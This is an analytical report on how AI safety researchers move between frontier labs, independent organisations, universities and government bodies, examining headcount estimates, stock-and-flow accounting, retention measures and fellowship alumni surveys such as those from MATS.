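# Data on the career paths of AI safety researchers across labs, nonprofits and government

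## What it takes to measure movement between sectors

AI safety researchers are people whose main job is researching how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. They work at the companies that build the most capable AI models, at nonprofits and firms that study those models from outside, at universities, and in government offices that test or oversee advanced AI. They also move between these institutions. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a job at a large philanthropic funder to join Anthropic.

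Stories like these are easy to find because the people involved often write about them. But nobody keeps a register of who works in the field and where, so it is much harder to establish whether more people move into the companies than out of them, and how long people stay in organisations outside the companies.

There are practical reasons to measure movement between sectors. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have told the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary, but if the companies keep it, many of the people with the skills to do the audits may already work for the companies under audit. Similarly, Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, worries that as companies draw professors and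 students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

Movement between sectors also matters to funders. A charity that pays for a training fellowship to strengthen outside oversight gets something different from what it intended if most graduates take jobs inside the companies. In the comments on Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of fellowship alumni, one grantmaker said that fellowship programmes are puzzling to evaluate. Another reader thought the critical unanswered question was how many alumni work for the leading AI companies, which companies they work for, and in what roles.

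The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to audits. The proposal addresses conflicts of interest between developers and auditing firms. Careers can create the same conflict for individuals, since an evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to go easy on it now.

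### Drawing the boundaries

Any count of moves depends on where the analyst puts the lines between sectors. Five sectors cover most of the ground:

- Safety teams at frontier labs, a frontier lab being a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.
- Other roles at those labs, including capabilities work, whose main aim is to make AI systems more powerful or useful rather than safer.
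- Independent safety organisations, meaning nonprofits or firms that work on AI safety and do not build frontier models themselves, such as METR, Redwood Research or Apollo Research.
- Universities, where professors run safety research groups staffed largely by students and postdoctoral researchers.
- Government AI safety bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the US center inside the Commerce Department.

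The definition of a safety researcher given above excludes other lab roles. Someone who moves from a lab's safety team to its capabilities work has therefore left the field without changing employer, and data that records only employers will not show the move.

Name changes also make staff harder to track. The US center began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. Someone searching career profiles for only one of these names would miss some of the staff.

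Lab engineers who spend part of the week on safety are harder to count. Statisticians had the same problem with university scientists, who also teach and do administrative work. The OECD's *Manual on the Measurement of Human Resources Devoted to S&T* (1995), known as the Canberra Manual, offers two methods. A headcount includes each person once, under their main activity. A count in full-time equivalents (FTE) adds up fractions of working time, so someone who spends 30 per cent of their time on research counts as 0.3. Ten lab engineers who each spend 30 per cent of their time on safety count as 3 FTE, but a headcount would include none of them as safety researchers. The OECD prefers headcounts for measuring people and accepts FTE for measuring effort. A headcount seems the natural choice for tracking career moves, but it leaves these engineers out of the safety field. McAleese's *AI Safety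 Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists safety organisations with a guessed FTE figure for each. It concentrates on full-time teams, and McAleese acknowledges that the real total could be significantly higher if many lab staff sometimes work on safety.

For-profit safety firms raise a different problem, because their sector depends on how the analyst sorts employers. Goodfire, for example, works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It belongs with Anthropic if employers are sorted by legal form, but with METR if they are sorted by whether they build frontier models. The second rule fits questions about oversight much better. The reader who pressed Clay for a breakdown by employer also insisted on this rule, asking about frontier labs rather than for-profit employers in general.

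Some researchers have no employer and live on grants. McAleese lists people who work alone as organisations of one. Official labour statistics would mostly miss them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions* says that JOLTS, the main US survey of hiring and turnover, counts additions to and departures from a payroll and excludes outside contractors and consultants. Under a payroll rule, a METR employee who spent a year on a personal grant and then came back would look like one person leaving the field and another entering it.

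People with two affiliations can cause the opposite error, because they can be counted twice. A commenter on McAleese's earlier *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* pointed out that one of the five people on the relevant page of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre had already been counted at another centre. The commenter also doubted that the Future of Life Institute belonged in a count of researchers, since it seemed to focus more on policy and building the field.

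Carlsmith's move could be recorded in three ways, depending on such decisions. He went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the documents that set out how it should behave. His old employer funds AI safety work and has also produced research on it. An analyst who counts the new job as safety research and the old employer as part of the independent sector would record a transfer from independents to labs. An analyst who leaves funders out of the field would record a newcomer to lab safety work. One who includes the funder but regards character design as product development would record an exit from the field.

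### Stocks, flows and the identity that connects them

A stock is the number of people in a sector at one moment, for instance everyone doing safety research at independent organisations on 1 January. A flow is the number of people who move from one sector to another over a period, usually a year. The net flow into a sector from another is the number of moves in minus the number of moves back over the same period. The OECD sets moves between sectors apart as "internal flows", because the people who make them stay inside the wider workforce, and it ties stocks and flows together with a simple equation. Applied to one sector of the AI safety field, the equation becomes:

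closing stock = opening stock + new entrants + moves in − moves out − exits from the field

Here, new entrants are people who come from outside AI safety. The identity holds by arithmetic, whatever people's reasons for moving. An invented example covers two sectors, independent organisations and lab safety teams, over one year.

| Invented figures | Independents | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | 100 |
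| New entrants | +60 | +30 |
| Moves in from the other sector | +5 | +20 |
| Moves out to the other sector | −20 | −5 |
| Exits from the field | −10 | −5 |
| Closing stock | 235 | 140 |

Both sectors grow, the independents by 35 people and the labs by 40, even though a net 15 people move from the independents to the labs. One in ten people in the independent sector left for a lab within the year, but an observer who saw only that the sector grew might conclude that it had no trouble keeping its staff.

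The observer also couldn't infer the direction of movement from the totals at the two dates, however accurate they were. Suppose instead that labs attract the 60 newcomers and independents only 30, while 20 people move from labs to independents and 5 go the other way. With the same exits as before, the independents again end at 235 and the labs at 140. The net flow is still 15 people, but now towards the independents.

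Without observing the moves themselves, an analyst can calculate the net flow into a sector from the change in its stock and a full count of the people entering and leaving the field there. In the tabulated example, the lab stock rises by 40. Subtracting the 30 new entrants and adding back the 5 exits gives a net inflow of 15 from other sectors. The method is sound in principle, but it is fragile because any error in the other figures changes the result by the same amount. An analyst who counted 45 new entrants at the labs instead of 30 would find no net flow.

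Counts of people and rates can also give different pictures of movement. In the example, 10 per cent of independents move to labs and 5 per cent of lab researchers move back. If both rates were 10 per cent, 20 people would move to labs and only 10 would move back, because the independent sector started out twice as large. The identity also gives every person the same weight. If the 20 who leave for labs are senior researchers and the 60 newcomers have just finished their degrees, the independent sector may have lost capacity even though it has more people.

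### Staying in an organisation, a sector or the field

Retention is the share of a defined group still in the same place after a stated time, where "place" can mean an organisation, a sector or the whole field. Education researchers have long had to distinguish between such levels. The Education Commission of the States' *Understanding Teacher Retention Data* points out that a teacher who has left a position may still be teaching in the same district or state, so attrition differs depending on the level measured.

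*Teacher Turnover* (2024), from the National Center for Education Statistics, shows how retention can differ when measured by school, by sector and across the profession. It divides US teachers into stayers, who remain at the same school a year later, movers, who teach at another school, and leavers, who have stopped teaching. Among public school teachers, 84 per cent stayed, 8 per cent moved and 8 per cent left; among private school teachers, the shares were 82, 6 and 12 per cent. The two groups stayed at their schools at similar rates, but 96 per cent of public school movers went to another public school, while only 54 per cent of private school movers went to another private one. If movers who stayed in their sector are counted with the stayers, sector retention was about 92 per cent for public schools and 85 per cent for private schools. Retention in teaching as a whole was 92 and 88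 per cent.

Differences in experience can distort comparisons of retention between groups. In the same data, 80 per cent of public school teachers with less than three years' experience stayed at their school, against 86 per cent of those with ten years or more. An independent safety organisation full of recent graduates might have lower retention than an older institution for that reason alone. Retention also depends on the length of the period measured. If 84 per cent stay each year, about 59 per cent of the original group remain after three years.

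### The data one would want

An ideal dataset would list every person who has worked in AI safety and every job they have held, with the employer, start and end dates, role, and share of time spent on safety. It would record changes of role within a company as well as changes of employer. It would also keep tracking people after they left the field, because otherwise nobody could tell an exit from missing data.

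Some governments come fairly close to this for whole populations. The Nordic countries have a tradition of central registers, and the OECD describes how Norway can combine a register of its population's education with one of employers and their employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Job-to-Job Flows* (2024) uses administrative job histories to trace workers from one employer to the next, and it includes the industry of both jobs. The Bureau had to decide how long a break between jobs can last before the change no longer counts as a move, as would anyone building a dataset on safety researchers. Its tables of origins and destinations include only people who start a new main job in the quarter they left the old one or in the next quarter, so a researcher who quit a lab and took most of a year off before joining a nonprofit would not appear as a move. AI safety is also not an industry in these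 statistics, and a transfer between teams at one company does not count as a change of employer.

Existing sources record movement between sectors incompletely or not at all. Headcount estimates, which are often rough, show how many people work in the field at a given time but not how they move. Fellowship alumni reports follow only people who passed through a programme. Clay's report covers only those who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and it doesn't formally define who still works in AI safety. Surveys depend on who replies, and the OECD cautions that response rates are often 10 to 20 per cent or lower. Career profiles and the affiliations on research papers give employers and approximate dates, but only for people who post or publish, and they seldom show a change of role within a lab.

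News reports cover the departures that people announce. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction went viral in September 2026. A colleague who left quietly that week, or who joined from a nonprofit, would not have made the news. Staffing records from independent organisations cover one employer at a time and may not include where people went next. Government bodies are small enough that a few moves can change the results, and they do not always share information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the American body as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

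## Headcount estimates for labs, independent organisations and government

Most of what is known about the size of each sector comes from two lists Stephen McAleese compiled, in 2022 and September 2025. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he estimates that the field has about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 figures were about 300 and 100, so by these estimates the field nearly tripled in three years.

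In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist gave a much higher figure for safety staff at the leading labs than McAleese had. Depending on the count, the labs are either a fairly minor employer of technical safety researchers or the largest one.

### How McAleese made his estimates

McAleese started with a spreadsheet of organisations and their founding years. He found the organisations through web searches, Gemini Deep Research (an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results) and data from Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers. For each organisation, he then looked at the team page, LinkedIn and who had written its published work. He told a reader who asked that the final FTE figure was "an intuitive guess based on this information". For the labs, he relied on published research agendas and papers, and estimated how many people it took to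 produce them.

McAleese's 2022 estimate was narrower in scope, but he was more open about his uncertainty and gave a 95 per cent range for each organisation. He put DeepMind's technical safety staff at 20 (range 5 to 60) and Anthropic's at 15 (range 5 to 40). His point estimates summed to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded up to 300 and 100. He added up the low ends and the high ends to get a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total, so the true total would reach either extreme only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. The guesses could all be too low, because if team pages tend to leave people out, a method that relies on them will undercount nearly everywhere.

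The 2025 list gives no ranges, but its total of 604 active technical FTEs is above the top of the 2022 range, which is some evidence that the field grew. However, McAleese also searched more widely the second time. The 2022 technical list had 21 named groups and a catch-all row of 80 people, most of them independent researchers, students and trainees. The 2025 list has 69 rows, including several AI security firms, a type of group absent from the first list.

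McAleese changed some of his estimates substantially after readers commented on them. In 2022 he raised his estimates of non-technical headcount at OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 after feedback. In 2025 a reader noticed that Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese said this was a mistake and removed a row, and the table now lists Apart with 30 FTEs.

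The edits left some totals inconsistent. The technical rows now sum to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three organisations that closed in 2024, and McAleese's text gives the same two numbers. The foot of the table still shows 645, the total from the first version. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

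### The sectors in the 2025 list

McAleese grouped organisations by research topic. The figures below come from his two tables, regrouped by type of employer and excluding the three organisations that have closed.

| Sector | Technical FTEs | Share | Non-technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% | 20 | 4% |
| Independent organisations | 327 | 54% | 331 | 68% |
| Universities | 136 | 23% | 53 | 11% |
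| Government | 51 | 8% | 85 | 17% |
| Total | 604 | 100% | 489 | 100% |

The 90 technical FTEs at labs are 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The UK AI Security Institute has 50 technical FTEs, nearly all of the government total. The non-technical government FTEs are 50 at the EU AI Office, 25 at the UK institute and 10 at the US center. All of these numbers are McAleese's guesses rather than official staffing figures.

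The independent sector includes for-profit firms such as Goodfire (29 FTEs) and people who work alone. It also includes 48 FTEs at MATS and two shared research hubs, Constellation in California and the London Initiative, where some of the staff run programmes and do no research. The non-technical organisations include campaign groups such as Pause AI (20 FTEs) and the funder Open Philanthropy (15 FTEs). A count of only people whose main job is research would exclude many of these staff.

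A few placements are also debatable. Two Chinese bodies, with 15 non-technical FTEs between them, count as independent in the table. Moving them to government would raise that sector's non-technical share from 17 to 20 per cent.

People who know particular organisations have corrected some of McAleese's figures. He estimated 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there said 18 was closer. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against McAleese's 30, and another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre said its 25 FTEs did a broad range of work on AI ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of this work concerned the risks McAleese had in mind. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated that figure.

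The Berkeley researcher objected more generally that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many academics do safety research without calling it that, in departments that would not appear on a list of safety organisations. The researcher also thought that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the whole field.

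If this objection is right, the size of the errors varies by sector. A nonprofit of thirty people that works only on AI safety is easy to find, and much easier to count than a safety team inside a company with thousands of employees or a professor with two students who work on safety among other things. The 54 per cent share for independent organisations is therefore probably too high, though the list gives no way to tell by how much.

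### Problems with using the lists to measure growth

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical FTEs and 24 per cent for technical organisations. McAleese got these rates by fitting an exponential curve to yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. For the FTE totals, he applied each organisation's current figure to every year since it was founded, rather than using historical headcounts. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 technical safety FTEs in every year from 2010, when it started, to 2025.

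A reader who had been around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then, while McAleese's chart showed about 50. The chart counted 30 people at DeepMind, 10 each at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 5 at GoodAI, and one professor. The DeepMind figure, more than half of the 2015 estimate, is its staff count from a decade later. McAleese agreed that the estimate was too high. He suggested that a more realistic model would have each organisation start at one FTE and grow linearly, as he had roughly done in 2022, though this would work badly for organisations that grow fast and then level off.

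The assumption that organisations never change size distorts comparisons between sectors more than the exchange about 2015 suggests, because all growth then has to come from new organisations. Between 2022 and 2025, the technical list gains 243 FTEs from organisations founded in 2023 or later and loses 25 from the three closures. Labs account for only 5 of the 243, because Meta's team is the only new lab team. Anthropic is listed at 40 FTEs in both 2021, when it was founded, and 2025, even though McAleese's own guess in 2022 was 15.

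As a result, labs' share of technical FTEs appears to fall from 22 per cent in 2022 to 15 per cent in 2025. This could happen without any change at the labs, because any sector made up of a few older employers that keep hiring will seem to shrink relative to one where people keep founding new organisations.

The growth rate also depends heavily on the 2022 starting figure. The backdated list has 386 technical FTEs for 2022, which implies growth of 16 per cent a year to reach 604. The 277 that McAleese estimated at the time implies 30 per cent, and his rounded figures of 300 and 600 imply 26 per cent.

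Comparing the two lists directly avoids the backdating, but the lists differ in coverage. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had 55 of the 277 technical researchers (20 per cent) on the 2022 list and 85 of 604 (14 per cent) on the 2025 list. Part of that drop must come from McAleese finding more groups outside the labs, including some that had existed for years. Stanford's Center for AI Safety, for example, has 20 FTEs and a founding date of 2018 on the 2025 list but did not appear by name in 2022. Changes for single organisations are no more reliable. OpenAI's estimate fell from 20 to 15, but the 2022 estimate had a range of 5 to 50.

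Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised his estimates for past years upwards. His 2022 estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, and his 2025 estimate for the same year was more than 100. The reader suggested that each new edition adds people who had already been working in the field for years. The reader calculated that, if this pattern holds, the current figure is too low by 50 to 100 per cent.

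McAleese more or less conceded the reader's point by replying that he had included more organisations, but he added that he had also switched to the model with constant headcounts. That switch weakens the reader's calculation, because backdating would raise the totals for the early years even if he had found nobody new. The 2025 total seems likely to be too low as well, but the size of the past revisions is a poor guide to how much.

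Inflated figures for the early years also make comparisons with the rest of the AI industry unreliable. One reader put growth in capabilities work at 30 to 40 per cent a year and inferred that safety was falling behind, but the inflated figures make safety's growth look slower than it was. McAleese also reports growth of about 30 per cent a year for non-technical work, but he fitted a straight line to that data. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. As further evidence of non-technical growth, he cites a rise in Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" from 45 in 2022 to over 300. Researchers choose these tags themselves, so some of the increase may come from people relabelling existing work.

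### Olson's count of safety staff at four labs

In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading AI companies. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short commentary on the column, reports her figure as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies have more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff would make up 3.4 per cent.

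Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that the column doesn't define "safety". The 373 could include people working on alignment research, policy, trust and safety (dealing with abusive uses of a product) or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Olson opens with worries about errors and about harm to users' mental health, which suggests a broader idea of safety than McAleese's.

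McAleese counted 85 technical FTEs at three of these labs and did not list xAI. If Olson's 373 replace those 85, labs have 378 of 892 technical FTEs, or 42 per cent, which is more than the 327 at independent organisations. However, this share combines a broad count for labs with a narrow count for everyone else. If Olson's number includes policy staff, it should also replace the non-technical lab staff, and the total should cover both of McAleese's lists. The labs' share is then 28 per cent, up from 10 per cent before the substitution.

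Some of the gap between 85 and 373 could be real growth, since the two counts are about six months apart. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from around the start of 2026, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make models behave as intended, was growing at "3x per year". Even if safety staff at all three labs had grown that fast, 85 would have become only about 147 after six months.

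| Assumption | Lab FTEs | All FTEs | Lab share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical list | 90 | 604 | 15% |
| Same list, three labs growing 3x per year for six months | 152 | 666 | 23% |
| Olson's 373 as technical staff | 378 | 892 | 42% |
| Olson's 373 as technical and non-technical staff | 378 | 1,361 | 28% |

Even this fast growth explains only 62 of the 288 additional people. To reach 373 through hiring alone, the labs' safety staff would have had to more than quadruple in half a year. Most of the gap must therefore come from a wider definition of safety work or people McAleese missed.

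The figures for single companies suggest the same. According to Mentat, reports put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. McAleese had 15 for OpenAI, and hiring cannot plausibly explain a thirteenfold increase in six months. If the 200 are part of Olson's 373, OpenAI alone accounts for almost two thirds of the gap, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have about 170 safety staff between them, compared with McAleese's 70. Hiring, undercounting and a somewhat broader definition could together explain that smaller difference.

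McAleese's lab figures are probably too low, as some readers objected, and Olson's total probably includes people who do not do safety research. The labs' share of technical researchers is likely between 15 and 42 per cent, which is too wide a range to tell whether labs or independent organisations employ more of them.

Olson's 3.4 per cent is also a poor measure of change over time because it depends on how fast the rest of the company grows. Mentat mentions a report from the same week that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total headcount in 2026. If OpenAI did so and kept the same safety staff, the safety share there would fall by almost half.

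### Growth claims for single teams

In the same interview, Kidd said that FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, was doubling every year, and that MATS had doubled every year of its existence. He gave no headcounts for any of the three organisations and did not say whether he meant staff or fellows at MATS. He chose these teams as examples of fast growth when asked whether the field has enough jobs, so they are not a representative sample of safety teams.

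McAleese's numbers allow a rough check. He put FAR AI at 10 researchers in 2022 and 15 in 2025, or growth of about 14 per cent a year. Doubling every year from 10 would have produced 80. Either the doubling had only recently begun when Kidd spoke, or McAleese's 2025 figure is much too low. For Anthropic as a whole, McAleese's estimates rose from 15 to 40 over the same three years, or 39 per cent a year, which is far slower than tripling every year. One team can triple while the company's other safety teams grow slowly, especially if that team starts small or absorbs people from elsewhere in the company.

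Kidd also said in The Cognitive Revolution interview that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. If so, the team had at least 19 people, nearly half of the 40 McAleese estimated for all of Anthropic's technical safety work. Anthropic also has a well-known interpretability team, and McAleese listed the company under interpretability. Kidd's remark gives some support to readers who thought 40 was too low.

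More recent data on the labs covers whole companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a database, last updated in November 2026, with figures on staff, revenue, funding and computing power at many of the main developers. It could supply an up-to-date staff total for a calculation like Olson's, but not the number of safety staff. Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, but cautions that postings show the roles a company wants to fill, not the people who work there.

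### What headcounts leave out about movement

McAleese's technical list records which organisations closed but not where their researchers went next, which is what matters for a study of career paths. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute appears there with 10 technical FTEs and a closing date of 2024. It also appears in the non-technical list, as an advocacy organisation with 5 FTEs and a founding date of 2024. Five of its researchers may have switched to advocacy while the other five left, or all ten may have left and the institute hired five new people. The Future of Humanity Institute and a New York University group led by Sam Bowman also closed in 2024, with 15 FTEs between them.

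McAleese's lists also don't show where a new organisation's staff came from. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, first appears in the technical list in 2023 with 50 FTEs, who could have come from labs, universities, nonprofits or outside the field. Neither list has the figures on entries and exits needed for the accounting identity.

Fast growth at a lab is just as ambiguous. If Anthropic's 40 technical safety FTEs really did triple in a year, the company would need at least 80 more people. If half of them came from independent organisations, that sector would lose about 12 per cent of its 327 technical staff, but it would lose nobody if they all came straight from university or from elsewhere in the technology industry.

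## What fellowship programmes report about their alumni

Research fellowships pay people early in their careers to spend a few months on a safety project with an experienced mentor. Many programmes later publish figures on what their alumni did next. Unlike headcounts, these figures cover a defined group of people from a known starting point. They could therefore show how newcomers divide between labs, independent organisations, universities and government, but most show only how many alumni stayed in the field.

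The programmes have become large relative to the field. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed talent shortages in AI safety, estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. McAleese estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 FTEs in 2025. MATS, the largest of the research fellowships, says that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If the same share of all the 2026 graduates took full-time safety jobs, the field would more than double in a year. That seems unlikely even if McAleese's figure is much too low. Some people attend several programmes, and less selective programmes may place far fewer of their graduates than MATS does.

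### How a placement report is made

Programme staff first decide who counts as an alumnus. Months or years later, they ask those people what they are doing now, usually in a survey. They then calculate the share of respondents who chose each answer.

Fellowship programmes normally publish their own alumni results, and they have a stake in those results because they use them to raise money and attract applicants. Unusually, AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018 on a small budget, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the estimate least flattering to the camp.

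The results depend heavily on when programmes survey their alumni. Many alumni spend the first months after a fellowship living on a grant or applying for jobs, so an early survey reaches them before they have settled into a position. A survey of several cohorts combines people who finished last summer with people who finished two years earlier.

LASR Labs, a London research programme, has advertised that 90 per cent of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". Someone who took a safety job for six months and then moved to capabilities work would still count. A cohort's share on this definition can rise over time but never fall, so it cannot measure retention. A programme can measure retention by reporting the share of alumni working in the field on a stated date, provided it also reaches those who have left the field.

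A programme can ask alumni what they work on, who employs them, or both. The answer options it offers determine whether its report shows which sectors alumni work in. In its best-known survey, MATS asked mainly what alumni work on.

### The 2024 MATS survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent, which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of the respondents, 49 per cent (35 people) were "working/interning on AI alignment/control", 29 per cent (21 people) were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 per cent (one person) were working or interning on capabilities. The other 15 or so gave different answers.

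MATS originally put the share of alumni in capabilities roles at 7 per cent, based on five people. Two of them had not finished the programme before winter 2023–24, so they were outside the survey's scope. Two of the other three first replied in September 2024, after the cut-off for the statistics, which left one person out of 72. Adding the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1 per cent, but MATS argued that this would be misleading because several other alumni who replied late were also left out.

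All three versions use defensible rules about whom to include, but the highest is five times the lowest. With 72 respondents, each additional person counted as working on capabilities adds 1.4 percentage points. The roles are also hard to classify. In MATS's list, one of the three people described their work as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so the second job is capabilities work on almost any definition. The incubator job looks more like work for the safety field.

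The 49 per cent includes people at labs, which matters more for the question of movement. A reader asked whether the category covered safety roles at labs and said they would like to see that share separately. MATS replied that alumni on lab safety teams had generally ticked the alignment and control option, and that some had also ticked capabilities. The published shares therefore don't show how many of the 35 people were at labs and how many were at nonprofits. MATS said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, mostly from public information, and would share the results.

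The written answers show some of the group's variety. One person was doing a PhD at Imperial based on an idea from the fellowship, another had co-founded a for-profit safety company, and a third was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. A fourth was about to pause a PhD to join a safety team at Anthropic. A survey that records only current work would list this person at a university and miss the move to a lab a few weeks later.

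### What the people who did not reply could change

About 85 of the 157 alumni did not answer, so without assumptions about them, the survey gives only a range for the share of all alumni in each kind of work. Among those who answered, 56 were doing alignment research, either employed or independent. The share of all alumni doing this work is therefore between 36 per cent (56 of 157), if none of the non-respondents do it, and 90 per cent (141 of 157), if all of them do.

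| Current work | Respondents | Share of respondents | Lowest share of all alumni | Highest share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alignment research | 56 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 35 | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 21 | 29% | 13% | 68% |
| Capabilities | 1 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 55% |

The limits show how much the 78 per cent figure depends on assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents. The extremes themselves are very unlikely, whether that means all 85 non-respondents having gone to work on capabilities or none of them still doing alignment research.

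It is fairly safe to conclude that most alumni of these cohorts were still in alignment research. More than three quarters of respondents were, and only 23 of the 85 non-respondents (27 per cent) would have to be for the total to reach a majority. If non-respondents did alignment research at half the rate of respondents, the overall share would be about 57 per cent.

The capabilities figure is much more sensitive to non-response. If one in ten non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share of all alumni would be about 6 per cent, more than four times the published figure. Non-respondents may also be more likely than respondents to work on capabilities. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys, and someone on a pretraining team may not want to tell a safety programme. But anyone in a demanding new job might ignore the survey, including people on lab safety teams.

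### The extension cohort of 2024

Many MATS fellows apply to stay on after the main programme to finish their research. In a separate retrospective, MATS followed up the 36 people who stayed on between April and July 2024. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of them answered a survey or gave an interview. Of those 18, a third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were in PhD programmes, 17 per cent had no work, 6 per cent worked at technical safety organisations, and another 6 per cent were building skills in industry outside AI safety.

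These shares describe only 18 people, so the 6 per cent at technical safety organisations is one person and the 17 per cent without work is three. The listed shares add up to only 83 per cent, which leaves three people unaccounted for. Elsewhere in the retrospective, MATS says that about 17 per cent found work at established organisations and that one person co-founded a new safety organisation, Decode Research. The extra people at established organisations may account for most of the missing people, but MATS does not reconcile the two figures.

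MATS reports that 61 per cent of the 18 were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent were doing some safety-related work. Among all 36, the share working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the other 18 were doing so, to 81 per cent, if all of them were. The share without work could be anywhere from 8 to 58 per cent.

The extension data are more useful for studying which sectors people enter because MATS had also asked about their plans. Sixteen people answered a survey near the end of the extension. MATS says that most scholars were aiming for a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and did. Several had tried and failed, and at least one person who had aimed for a lab was out of work. One person joined a lab in a technical role outside safety. A count of employers would include this move but would not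 show that the person had left safety research.

MATS names the shortage of safety positions as one cause of unemployment, and respondents worried about job adverts that required three to five years of engineering experience. Many of the independent researchers were looking for something permanent. A third of respondents were working independently in December 2024, but that figure is weak evidence of whether they preferred independence to a lab. Some worked independently because the labs had not hired them, and might have moved as soon as a lab made an offer.

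Five months is also a short time. Someone who started a PhD in autumn 2024 could end up in any sector, and MATS acknowledges that careers often take longer to settle. The published follow-up includes no later check on the same 18 people, so it doesn't show whether those in independent research eventually found jobs, or where.

### MATS's later claims

MATS had counted 446 fellows over four years when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. It said about 80 per cent of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security" and around 10 per cent had co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. If the percentages apply to all 446, about 357 work in the field and 45 are co-founders.

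The post is a recruitment notice and gives no date, response rate or method for either number. The 80 per cent describes a different population from the 78 per cent reported in 2024, so it does not confirm the earlier figure. About 157 of the 446 fellows were in the first four cohorts, so almost two thirds came later. The categories also differ, since the earlier figure was for alignment research, including independent work, while the later one covers "safety/security" and may include jobs in policy or in running programmes.

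The later fellows may also have different career prospects. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. He also says its mentors and research topics have shifted from theory towards experiments with machine learning models, which require the skills labs hire for. A critic in the same discussion complained that the field's growth was "just shoveling talent into" the labs. If the critic is right, the 2024 survey understates how many recent fellows go to labs, but the published placement figures are not enough to confirm this.

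In a forum discussion about whether training programmes might do more harm than good, MATS said that its long-run career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. It presented this as a good result because it put the break-even point at roughly one new safety researcher for every hundred new capabilities researchers. The reasoning is that each addition matters more in safety because the field has far fewer people. One participant gave an invented example in which 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, so adding 500 to each changes the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. Another replied that some alignment research itself speeds up capabilities, in which case head counts miss much of the effect.

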